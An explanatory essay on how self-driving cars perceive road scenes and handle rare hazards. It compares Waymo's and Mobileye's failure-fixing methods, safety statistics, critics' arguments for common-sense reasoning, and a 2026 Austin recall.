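# Rare hazards and common sense in self-driving cars: can fixing perception failures one by one ever be enough?

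## How a self-driving car reads a road scene, and what counts as a rare hazard

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and makes the decisions a human driver would otherwise make. Such cars already work as taxis in a number of US cities, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an Alphabet company, leads that business, and the magazine Entrepreneur put its 2026 fleet at nearly 4,000 cars across 15 metropolitan areas. The cars handle ordinary traffic well but still go wrong in unusual scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one such scene, in which a vehicle is burning on the road ahead and the lanes past it are clear. A car that looked only for free space would drive past the flames. Most people would turn around or take another street, because fires spread and a fire engine will need the room.

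In July 2026, at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks and one of them caught fire, according to Entrepreneur, which cited the New York Times. A bystander cannot tell whether a car's software failed to detect the fireworks or detected them and kept driving. These faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a car gets from sensor data to steering.

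### From sensors to steering

Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record color and fine detail, so the car uses them to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar scans the surroundings with laser beams and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives accurate distances by day or night. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects in nearly any weather. Waymo's sixth-generation hardware also includes microphones that can often pick up a siren, and its direction, before the ambulance comes into view (Waymo, 2026). The sensors overlap because they fail in different conditions. Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, note that fog and snow blur camera images and leave lidar with sparse, noisy points, while radar keeps working, though at a coarser resolution than the other two. Tesla relies on cameras alone.

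*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical method of turning these signals into driving, a chain of separate programs. The car first works out where it is, often using a detailed map. Perception then finds and classifies objects (detection) and follows each one from frame to frame to estimate its speed and heading (tracking). Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake.

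When the car approaches the burning vehicle, the detection stage draws a box around it and labels it "vehicle". Tracking measures its speed as zero, and prediction forecasts no movement. The planner finds the neighboring lane empty and picks a path through it, which takes the car right beside the fire even though every stage in the chain has worked as designed.

Engineers call this design modular. A team can test, repair or replace one module without touching the rest, but an error in an early module can affect every later one. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes less visible problems. Developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that are only weakly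 related to good driving, and the summary that reaches the planner can omit much of what the sensors recorded. If that summary has fields for an object's type, size and speed but none for "on fire", the planner never receives that information, even if the camera recorded the fire clearly.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, or a planned path. Training adjusts the whole model at once, based on how well the car ends up driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to this design in 2024 and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In principle, smoke can affect the steering of such a system even if no engineer has defined smoke. Whether it does depends on the training examples, and when the car makes a mistake, there may be no intermediate record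 to show where the error arose.

In practice the two designs have converged. Guan and colleagues stress that many end-to-end systems still build maps and object lists internally. These systems are end-to-end because training shapes those parts to serve the final plan. Waymo uses its own mixture of the two designs. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, which can flag the burning vehicle, is a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

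### Known categories and occupied space

Perception systems also differ in what they can detect. A conventional detector has a fixed list of categories (car, pedestrian, cyclist and so on) and draws a box around each instance it finds. An object outside those categories may get a wrong label or no box. Objects without a fixed shape also cause trouble. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) mentions excavators and trailers, whose outlines change as they move, and gravel and garbage, which have no standard outline.

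An occupancy network, the alternative that Tesla made prominent in 2022, lets a car avoid an object without first identifying it. The network divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts whether each one is occupied. *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark for such networks, includes a shopping cart and a dustbin labelled "occupied, unknown", which is enough information for a car to steer around them.

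This greatly reduces one kind of perception failure. It helps little with the burning vehicle, because the lane beside the fire is empty. The label "occupied" also doesn't say what the object is. The unknown objects in *Occ3D* include a dustbin and a flying banner, and a driver would brake much harder for the dustbin.

### Rare, unfamiliar and difficult

Engineers call these oddities the long tail, but they use the term loosely. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of other road users, criticizes most studies for equating the long tail with scarce data or difficulty of prediction and leaving out how dangerous the situation is. For safety, the most useful definition of the long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together make up a real share of the risk.

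Situations that are each very rare can be common when counted together. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car would then meet an odd situation every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives a million miles would meet about a hundred, nearly all of different kinds, and miss the other 99 percent of kinds. More driving helps slowly because each additional hour consists mostly of common scenes, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026). The paper sorts rare scenes into those with rare objects (debris, animals), rare layouts (a temporary lane closure), rare behavior (a vehicle on the wrong side of the road) and rare conditions (such as glare or snow). Work zones tend to combine several of these.

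Edge cases are individual situations from the tail. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, define an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. By "rare" they mean that a full-scale fleet will still meet the situation often enough to have a problem. They class a bizarre object far from the road as an anomaly rather than an edge case, because the car doesn't need to respond to it. Some writers reserve "corner case" for several ordinary conditions that coincide, such as moderate rain on a curve in dense traffic with sudden braking ahead, but most people use the two terms interchangeably.

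"Out-of-distribution" describes how a scene relates to a network's training data, not the road itself. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) express this as a formula in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Let x be what the sensor records, y the correct label for it, and P the distribution of such pairs in the training data. They call a new pair a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, which means that the training data contained almost nothing like it. An airplane on an otherwise normal street meets this condition, and so does a normal street in fog if the developers trained the network only on clear days. If they add foggy streets to the training data, fog no longer counts as a corner case, although it is still just as hard to see through.

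A scene can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. Some rare scenes are easy. The driving dataset behind *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night scenes as long-tail because 88 percent of its recordings come from daytime. It also includes overtaking and lane changes in that category. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, likes the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Few training sets will contain such a pedestrian, but if the system still registers a pedestrian, the right action is to leave the person room, as usual.

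Scenes in which every object is familiar are harder. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two of them in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In one, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and go. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behavior depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. The formula of Schmidt and colleagues has trouble with such scenes, as they partly acknowledge. Networks differ in how much weight they give to location, so one may rate a known object in an unusual place as foreign while another rates it as normal. A car could therefore misread a scene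 that its own software rates as familiar.

Koopman prefers to call anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests would qualify if the drives used to collect the data avoided construction sites. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. It said such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). That is clearly true of city streets, but the scenes could still be edge cases in Koopman's sense if they were scarce in the training data, which would explain the failures but hardly excuse them. Koopman goes too far in holding that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. That definition makes it pointless to ask what share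 of such mistakes comes from unfamiliar scenes, because the answer would always be all of them.

### Where a failure arises, and what a fix changes

A detection failure occurs when the system misses an object or signal that is there. For example, a gray trailer may sit across the lane at dusk, but the system draws no box around it and marks no cubes of space as occupied, so the car keeps its speed.

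In an interpretation failure, the system detects what is there but misjudges what it means for driving. For example, when a police officer in a junction waves traffic through a red light, the system might detect the officer but classify them as a pedestrian who may be about to cross, so the car waits.

A priority failure happens later still, during planning. For example, the system may detect an ambulance approaching from behind and correctly conclude that the car should make way. But if the planner penalizes crossing a solid line more than it rewards moving over, the car will block the ambulance.

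To an outside observer, the three failures can look identical. In its letter, NHTSA faults cars that "failed to recognize and respond to" flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, a phrase that covers all three. The developer may learn more from its logs, at least if the system keeps a readable list of what it detected. If a network goes from pixels to steering, even the people who built it may find it hard to distinguish missing a cone from misjudging it.

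The distinction matters because developers have several quite different things in mind when they speak of fixing a failure.

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The examples available for learning | The car's behavior, until someone retrains the network |
| Retraining | The network's internal weights, and so possibly its behavior in any scene | Separate rules and maps |
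| New rule | The car's action wherever the rule's conditions hold | What the network registers and how it interprets it |
| Map edit | What the car expects at a particular place | Its behavior everywhere else |
| Narrower operating conditions | Which scenes the car meets | Its ability in the scenes it now avoids |
| Human procedure | Who decides in a hard case | The car's own ability |

A rule cannot help a car respond to an object it has not detected, because nothing triggers the rule. More pictures of traffic cones will not help a car that already detects every cone but misinterprets the row. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers who spend years adding rules for rare situations that people handle intuitively. Retraining affects the car's behavior in more situations than a rule does, which also makes its effects harder to confine.

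A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it is approved to drive. Waymo narrowed this domain in 2026 by suspending freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also recalled thousands of vehicles, TTNews (2026) reported. A recall is a safety-defect filing with NHTSA, and for a driverless fleet it usually means a software update rather than a garage visit. The suspension removed the hazard immediately but did not improve the cars' ability to handle construction zones.

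The most common way for people to help a self-driving car is remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere responds to the car's requests for help or advises it without steering. According to Waymo (2024), its assistants can see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and they can rewind. They can interpret scenes that the software can't, provided the car requests help in time.

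### Predicting a scene and making sense of it

The term "world model" recurs in arguments about the long tail and has two main uses. It can mean a learned model inside the car that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car's own actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. A planner can use such a model to predict and compare the outcomes of several paths before choosing one. The term can also mean a driving simulator that generates artificial scenes for training and testing. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) presented in February, generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its fleet may never encounter, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo also uses "world model" for the larger network from which it derives both its driving software and its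 simulator.

Common-sense scene reasoning is the use of general knowledge about objects, physics, people and rules to work out what a scene means and what may happen next. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the stock example of a driver who slows down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. An engineer could write a rule for balls, so the more interesting cases are those nobody wrote a rule for. Koopman describes driving toward a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with a clear gap between them. The scene felt wrong, so Koopman slowed down, and then saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs. That made sense only if the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see, which ran across the gap. Koopman was cautious before understanding the hazard. Caution and understanding are separate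 abilities, and a car might be better at one than the other.

People who work on driverless cars give three answers to how a car could handle the long tail of rare hazards. The first is to keep finding and fixing failures, expecting that a large fleet and fast learning from those failures will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The second is that the list of failures has no end, so a car must understand scenes well enough to handle those that nobody has listed. The third is that some scenes will always defeat the software, so a car must detect when it can't handle a scene, slow down or stop somewhere safe, and get help from a person.

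## The case for fixing failures as they are found

People who favor fixing failures one by one accept that nobody can list every rare hazard in advance. They argue that such a list is unnecessary because a large fleet will run into the hazards anyway, and a fix for one car's mistake goes to every car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes a repair cycle that lets a driverless system "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios".

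### Waymo's flywheel

Waymo calls this cycle its flywheel. Take the earlier case of the car that stays put while a police officer waves it through a red light. Going by Waymo's description, the repair would run roughly like this:

1. A model called the Critic reviews the fleet's driving, which amounts to millions of miles a week, and flags behavior that is dangerous, illegal, jerky or needlessly slow. Here it flags the car that sat still in front of a waving officer. Riders and local residents also send in complaints.
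2. Labeling software sorts the event, and Waymo generates a better version of it, in which the car follows the officer's signal.
3. Engineers retrain the driving model on the new examples. They train a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student", which imitates the teacher and fits on the car's computer.
4. A simulator runs the new software through challenging scenes, with artificial traffic that reacts to what the car does. The Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
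5. A safety review decides whether the new version is free of unreasonable risk. If it is, Waymo releases it to the fleet.

Waymo also runs an inner loop entirely in simulation, where the driving model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so the quality of the simulator limits how well the loop works.

Waymo can't repair a failure that goes unflagged. It says a driving model without a discerning critic risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the driving model and the simulator all derive from the same underlying network. If that network misclassifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, the Critic may rate the car's wait as sensible because of the same error that caused it. Rider complaints are a useful check because they come from people who understood the scene.

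Tesla gathers its examples mostly from customers' cars, in which a person supervises the software and can take over. It has far fewer unsupervised miles. Vaielettrico's *Guida autonoma, Waymo* puts them at 380,000, against more than 220 million for Waymo by March 2026. In the August post, Waymo calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads as aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that human supervisors handle odd situations without noticing, so the company never learns what the car would have done alone.

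That is a fair point, but a takeover also marks when a person thought the car was about to make a mistake, and a driverless fleet gets no such signal. Waymo is not neutral either. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* observes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt favor the company with the longest head start.

### Mobileye's search for kinds of failure

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, also believes in fixing failures but doubts that more driving data will be enough. Its argument, in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), starts from how slowly a network learns rare scenes. If a scene makes up a share p of the training data, it appears about pT times in T training examples, and each appearance pushes the network's internal weights in the right direction.

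Ordinary scenes also change the weights. These changes are partly random, because there are often several acceptable ways to drive through a scene and the data records only one. They mostly cancel, but the remainder grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The useful signal stands out from this noise only if p√(Td) is large enough, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d·p²). Because p is squared, a scene ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much training. The proof covers only a very simple network with artificial data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect that real networks do worse, but they haven't proved it.

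A companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), works out what this would mean for safety. In large networks, error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to a small negative power. With an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes about 10⁴⁰ times as much data. The figure is extremely sensitive to the exponent. At −0.3 it drops to about 10¹³, which is still more than any fleet could collect.

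They have a second complaint, about what training aims for. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Suppose a motorcyclist has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic, and the software gets this scene wrong every time. The scene is so rare that it barely affects the average, so training does almost nothing about it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would rather minimize the error in the worst kind of scene:

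min over θ of [ max over s of L(θ, s) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, s is a kind of scene that someone can describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and L(θ, s) is the average error over many variations of that scene. Averaging keeps one mislabeled picture from dominating the training.

Mobileye uses Meteor, an AI agent that searches millions of hours of recorded driving, to find the kinds of scenes a network handles worst. In one published example, a network misses some pedestrians. Meteor examines the misses and proposes that the network relies on seeing a head, a torso and legs, and so is more likely to miss people who are partly hidden. It then searches the recordings for scenes such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and tests the network on them. If the error is clearly worse than average, the scenes go into the training data; otherwise,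 Meteor drops the explanation. When the recordings hold too few examples, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones with varied weather, light and layout.

This is a better plan than waiting for the same failure to turn up again, but it assumes that the kinds of failure are finite in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the long tail "is huge, but it is enumerable", while Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), published the same day, describes "effectively infinite variation". Both can be true if endless scenes fall into a manageable number of kinds. The posts illustrate this with an airplane on the road and passengers spilling out of a bus, but examples can't show that the number of kinds is finite.

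Meteor also ignores "black swans" by design, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur, and it can only pursue failures that its language model can name. Mobileye's two worked examples, hidden pedestrians and small obstacles that blend into the road, are both detection failures. Misread scenes are probably harder to collect this way, because the meaning of an officer's gesture depends on the surrounding scene.

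### The price of another nine

Engineers often measure reliability in nines. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Every single nine is the same amount of work", he said, and he guessed that Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there. Karpathy had taken a ride in a Waymo car around 2014 that seemed perfect, and he thought then that the product was close. A decade later he still said that self-driving was not "near done", because developers keep finding pockets of behavior that need patching.

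Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives a higher estimate of the effort required. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of a talk to start-up founders, a working demonstration is at most 1 percent of the work, and later nines of reliability take an order of magnitude more effort.

The two similar-sounding estimates lead to very different totals. If the first nine takes one unit of work, five nines take five units by Karpathy's estimate. By Dolgov's, if each nine really takes ten times as much work as the last, they take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000, or 11,111 units. With Mobileye's exponent of 0.1, gaining each nine by adding data alone would take ten billion times as much data.

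Karpathy's and Dolgov's figures are rules of thumb from long experience, so the exact totals are rough, but it matters whether each nine takes more work than the last. If each takes about the same work, a patient company can keep patching until the risk is acceptable. If the work keeps multiplying, the company has to change its method along the way. Dolgov says Waymo did, because the later nines required redundant systems and layers of fallback instead of more of the same.

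A growing fleet also raises the success rate required. Waymo gives about half a million rides a week. If 99.999 percent of them went well, about five a week would still go wrong. A fleet ten times as large would need a rate of 99.9999 percent to keep the number at five.

### The safety record and who did the counting

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same areas, which would mean Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimated reduction is 95 percent, but this figure is based on about three Waymo crashes. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths.

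The Waymo data in the comparison come from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. They include every crash with an alleged injury in which something touched the Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault.

The human crash rate takes more work to calculate. Waymo's researchers start with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, leave out freeways, and divide the number of crashes by the miles that people drove there. They then raise the rate to account for the injury crashes that police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. They also weight it toward the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

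Even without the first adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and the reduction there is 82 percent. But the method doesn't adjust for the time of day, and a driverless car often has nobody inside to injure.

Waymo's own researchers did this counting, but their method has been peer reviewed. They published a study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims instead of police records. Its peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims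 than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent cars.

The most independent count comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, they kept the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police for 159 of these, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

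Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The study relied on its three authors' own judgment for the crashes but had to take the mileage from Waymo.

The two analyses differ sharply on how often human drivers have injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues, who use the whole urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes, is 1.27. In Phoenix, correcting for unreported crashes would be enough to explain the gap between the two benchmarks (1.95 and 1.33). In San Francisco it explains only a small part, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting toward dense streets. Waymo's cars do much better than people on either benchmark, so the direction of the result looks secure,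 though the exact percentage is less certain.

However, the record is weaker evidence about rare hazards than its size suggests. Nearly half of the 841 avoided crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicts 404. A car that is never drunk, tired or on the phone could avoid many of those without handling unusual scenes correctly. The comparison also omits freeways, where Waymo's cars drove through construction zones in 2026.

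The total also doesn't show whether the flywheel made the cars safe, because it reflects Waymo's maps, its remote assistants and its choice of where to drive as well. A better test is whether the crash rate falls as the repairs accumulate. Waymo's published totals combine all its software versions, but Teoh and colleagues give yearly figures. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. That fits a system that improves with experience. But the 2023 rate rests on only 16 crashes, and a drop of about a third is far short of the tenfold drop needed to add a nine.

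### Average harm and avoidable failures

A self-driving fleet can have a good average safety record and still fail in situations that any attentive person would handle. Suppose that a car meets a fallen motorcyclist, as in Mobileye's example, once every 50 million miles and crashes every time. Waymo's fleet would then have had about five such crashes by June 2026, which would have added little to the roughly 180 injury crashes it did have.

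Other failures, such as delays to emergency vehicles, rarely appear in federal crash data because they involve no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*.

The human benchmark is also fairly low, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a driverless service "safe". Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in studies of how well it avoids collisions, but it can't do the same for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles alert, sober people drive.

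Defenders of the cars reply that they should be judged by how much harm they cause. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), said after the insurers' study that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. He also complained, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' record. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

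This reply is convincing on whether the cars should be on the road. If they prevent hundreds of injuries and cause a few bizarre ones, keeping them parked until the bizarre ones stop would hurt more people. But the bizarre failures still matter, even to someone who cares only about total harm. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a mistake in one car is likely to recur wherever the scene does, whereas one drunk driver's crash is little evidence about how the next driver will behave. An average from city streets also may not hold on freeways or in snow.

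Shared software also helps the case for fixing failures as they are found, because a successful repair reaches every car. Waymo's recalls are a test of how well such repairs work in practice.

### Waymo's other safeguards

Waymo doesn't rely on repairs alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that there is no "one silver bullet". In the same post where it promises to address the long tail systematically, Waymo says that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road". One remedy it offers is simulation. Another is the vision-language model in its cars, which gives the driving software hints about scenes "far outside its standard training data", such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash site. Such models are too slow to control the car and poor at judging space. Waymo also keeps its onboard path checks, its operating limits and its remote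 assistants.

Mobileye is moving in the same direction. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the company is adding a slower layer to its cars' software to reason about context. Meteor already depends on a model that can describe what the driving software got wrong in a scene. For now, that model runs after the failure, on recorded video.

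## The case that a car must understand the scene, and what that would take

Several well-known critics, most of them veterans of AI or robotics, argue that a car must understand a strange scene as it encounters it, and that explaining a failure afterwards is not enough. They rely on three premises: new situations never run out, neural networks learn surface regularities instead of what underlies them, and people handle new situations by drawing on general knowledge. If all three are true, a developer could keep fixing failures forever and still have a car that gets the next strange scene wrong.

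### The critics and their remedies

In his August 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies mostly on the first premise. He argues that the more complicated a domain is, the more unanticipated outliers it contains, so he wants researchers to develop new methods for "the endless array of edge cases". One of his favorite examples is a Tesla that drove into a parked private jet in 2022 after its owner summoned it by phone. He complains that the car had no general idea that one shouldn't drive into large, expensive objects. The example is now dated, because an occupancy network would mark the jet as occupied space.

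Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that machines be given basic knowledge of time, space and causality in a form that software can reason with, combined with what networks learn from data.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep underestimating everyday abilities because people exercise them without effort or awareness. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA, compares driving software with chatbots in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She writes that both estimate what is likely from past data and that neither grasps context as a person would, so their failures are hard to predict.

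Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, begins *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) by asking why a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while driving software needs far more. His explanation is that the teenager already has a model of how the world works and only has to learn the driving itself.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) focuses more on how often people have to help the cars than on how networks learn. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business survives. His later post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists three groups of people behind Waymo's service: customer agents, remote staff who can give a car instructions, and gig workers who close doors that riders leave open. Brooks adds that bystanders have no way to communicate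 with the cars, though they can with a human driver.

So the critics agree more on what is missing than on how to supply it. Marcus and Davis want explicit knowledge, whereas LeCun thinks a network can acquire the knowledge by itself if its training makes it predict the right things. We can't tell which view is right just from the argument that general knowledge is missing.

### Testing the premises

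Few people dispute that new situations will keep coming. Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, if that person turns out not to be a police officer, or if the officer's detour leads onto a freeway the car may not use. Hogan sees "a million more what-ifs" and still concludes that the cars will master them "recall by recall". Both sides can accept that new situations will keep coming, but they need to know how much of the risk lies in situations that no fix has reached. That depends on how quickly the tail of rare situations thins out.

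It also depends on what counts as a new situation. An officer hidden behind a bus and one hidden behind a cement truck make quite different camera images, but a driver sees the same situation, because the officer is still there in both. The number of situations is a serious problem only for a system that can't recognize what they have in common, so the first premise matters mainly if the second is true.

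The evidence for the second premise is real, but it goes out of date quickly. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D models of familiar objects and found that a popular image classifier got about 97 percent of the possible poses wrong. It labeled one overturned school bus a snowplow. Networks have improved a great deal since then.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave AI models puzzles made of colored grids and asked for the underlying rule as well as the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. With images, accuracy fell sharply, although many of the stated rules were right. Likewise, a car may handle a test scene correctly by relying on a feature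 that will be absent next time, or handle it badly despite having detected more of what matters than its behavior suggests.

Defenders of learned systems reply that the problem lies in narrow training data. Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry learn only from the road data their developers collect, while its own simulator, the Waymo World Model, builds on a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. This training lets it generate a tornado that no Waymo car has driven near. The reply is partly persuasive, since the simulator plainly contains knowledge that didn't come from driving. But a simulator only has to show what a tornado looks like, while a car has to respond to one. Language models are another possible source of such knowledge, but a model that can describe a hazard may still be unable to drive safely when it meets one.

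The critics tend to overstate the third premise. Igal Raichelgauz writes in *Autonomous cars need common sense* that driverless cars "fail in ways that no human would" and cites Waymo's recall over flooded roads. Raichelgauz says an experienced driver knows instinctively that standing water may hide a washed-out road. But many drivers evidently don't act on that knowledge. The US National Weather Service says more than half of flood drownings happen when somebody drives into floodwater. LeCun's teenagers are a low standard too, because common sense shortens their lessons but doesn't replace experience. US drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, although they know that objects are solid and that children run into the road.

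A driver who sees double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time can slow down before any child appears, though even people who understand a scene can run out of time to react. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* relays the company's claim that its car hit the child at a lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. Waymo puts the two speeds at under 6 mph and about 14 mph. The comparison is fair for braking, but it covers only what happens after the child appears. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into, among other things, whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand.

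Still, people have an ability that the recalls suggest the cars lack. Hogan describes a first encounter with a rolling roadblock, in which a California police car weaves across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan didn't know the maneuver's name or purpose, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo car in the same position tried to get past. Even limited general knowledge would be enough to guess that an officer weaving across the road with lights on wants other drivers to keep back.

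The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than its proponents usually draw, which is that someone or something must connect a new scene to what is already known about scenes of that kind. At present, engineers do much of this work after a failure, and remote staff do some of it during the drive. How much of it the car must do by itself is still an open question, and the answer depends on what the work involves.

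### The crash in Austin

In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall about junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* give the same sequence of events from the filing, numbered 26E087:

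1. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand.
2. An officer signaled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line.
3. Cross traffic passed in front of the car and briefly hid the officer.
4. The junction then appeared clear, and the car drove into it.
5. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in May, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), almost certainly describes the same event, although the public copy leaves out the day. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, just after 10 a.m., and adds that one of the officers had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph and slowed to yield, but the two cars' front corners hit. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

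Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished the rollout on November 6 and filed the recall about two weeks later.

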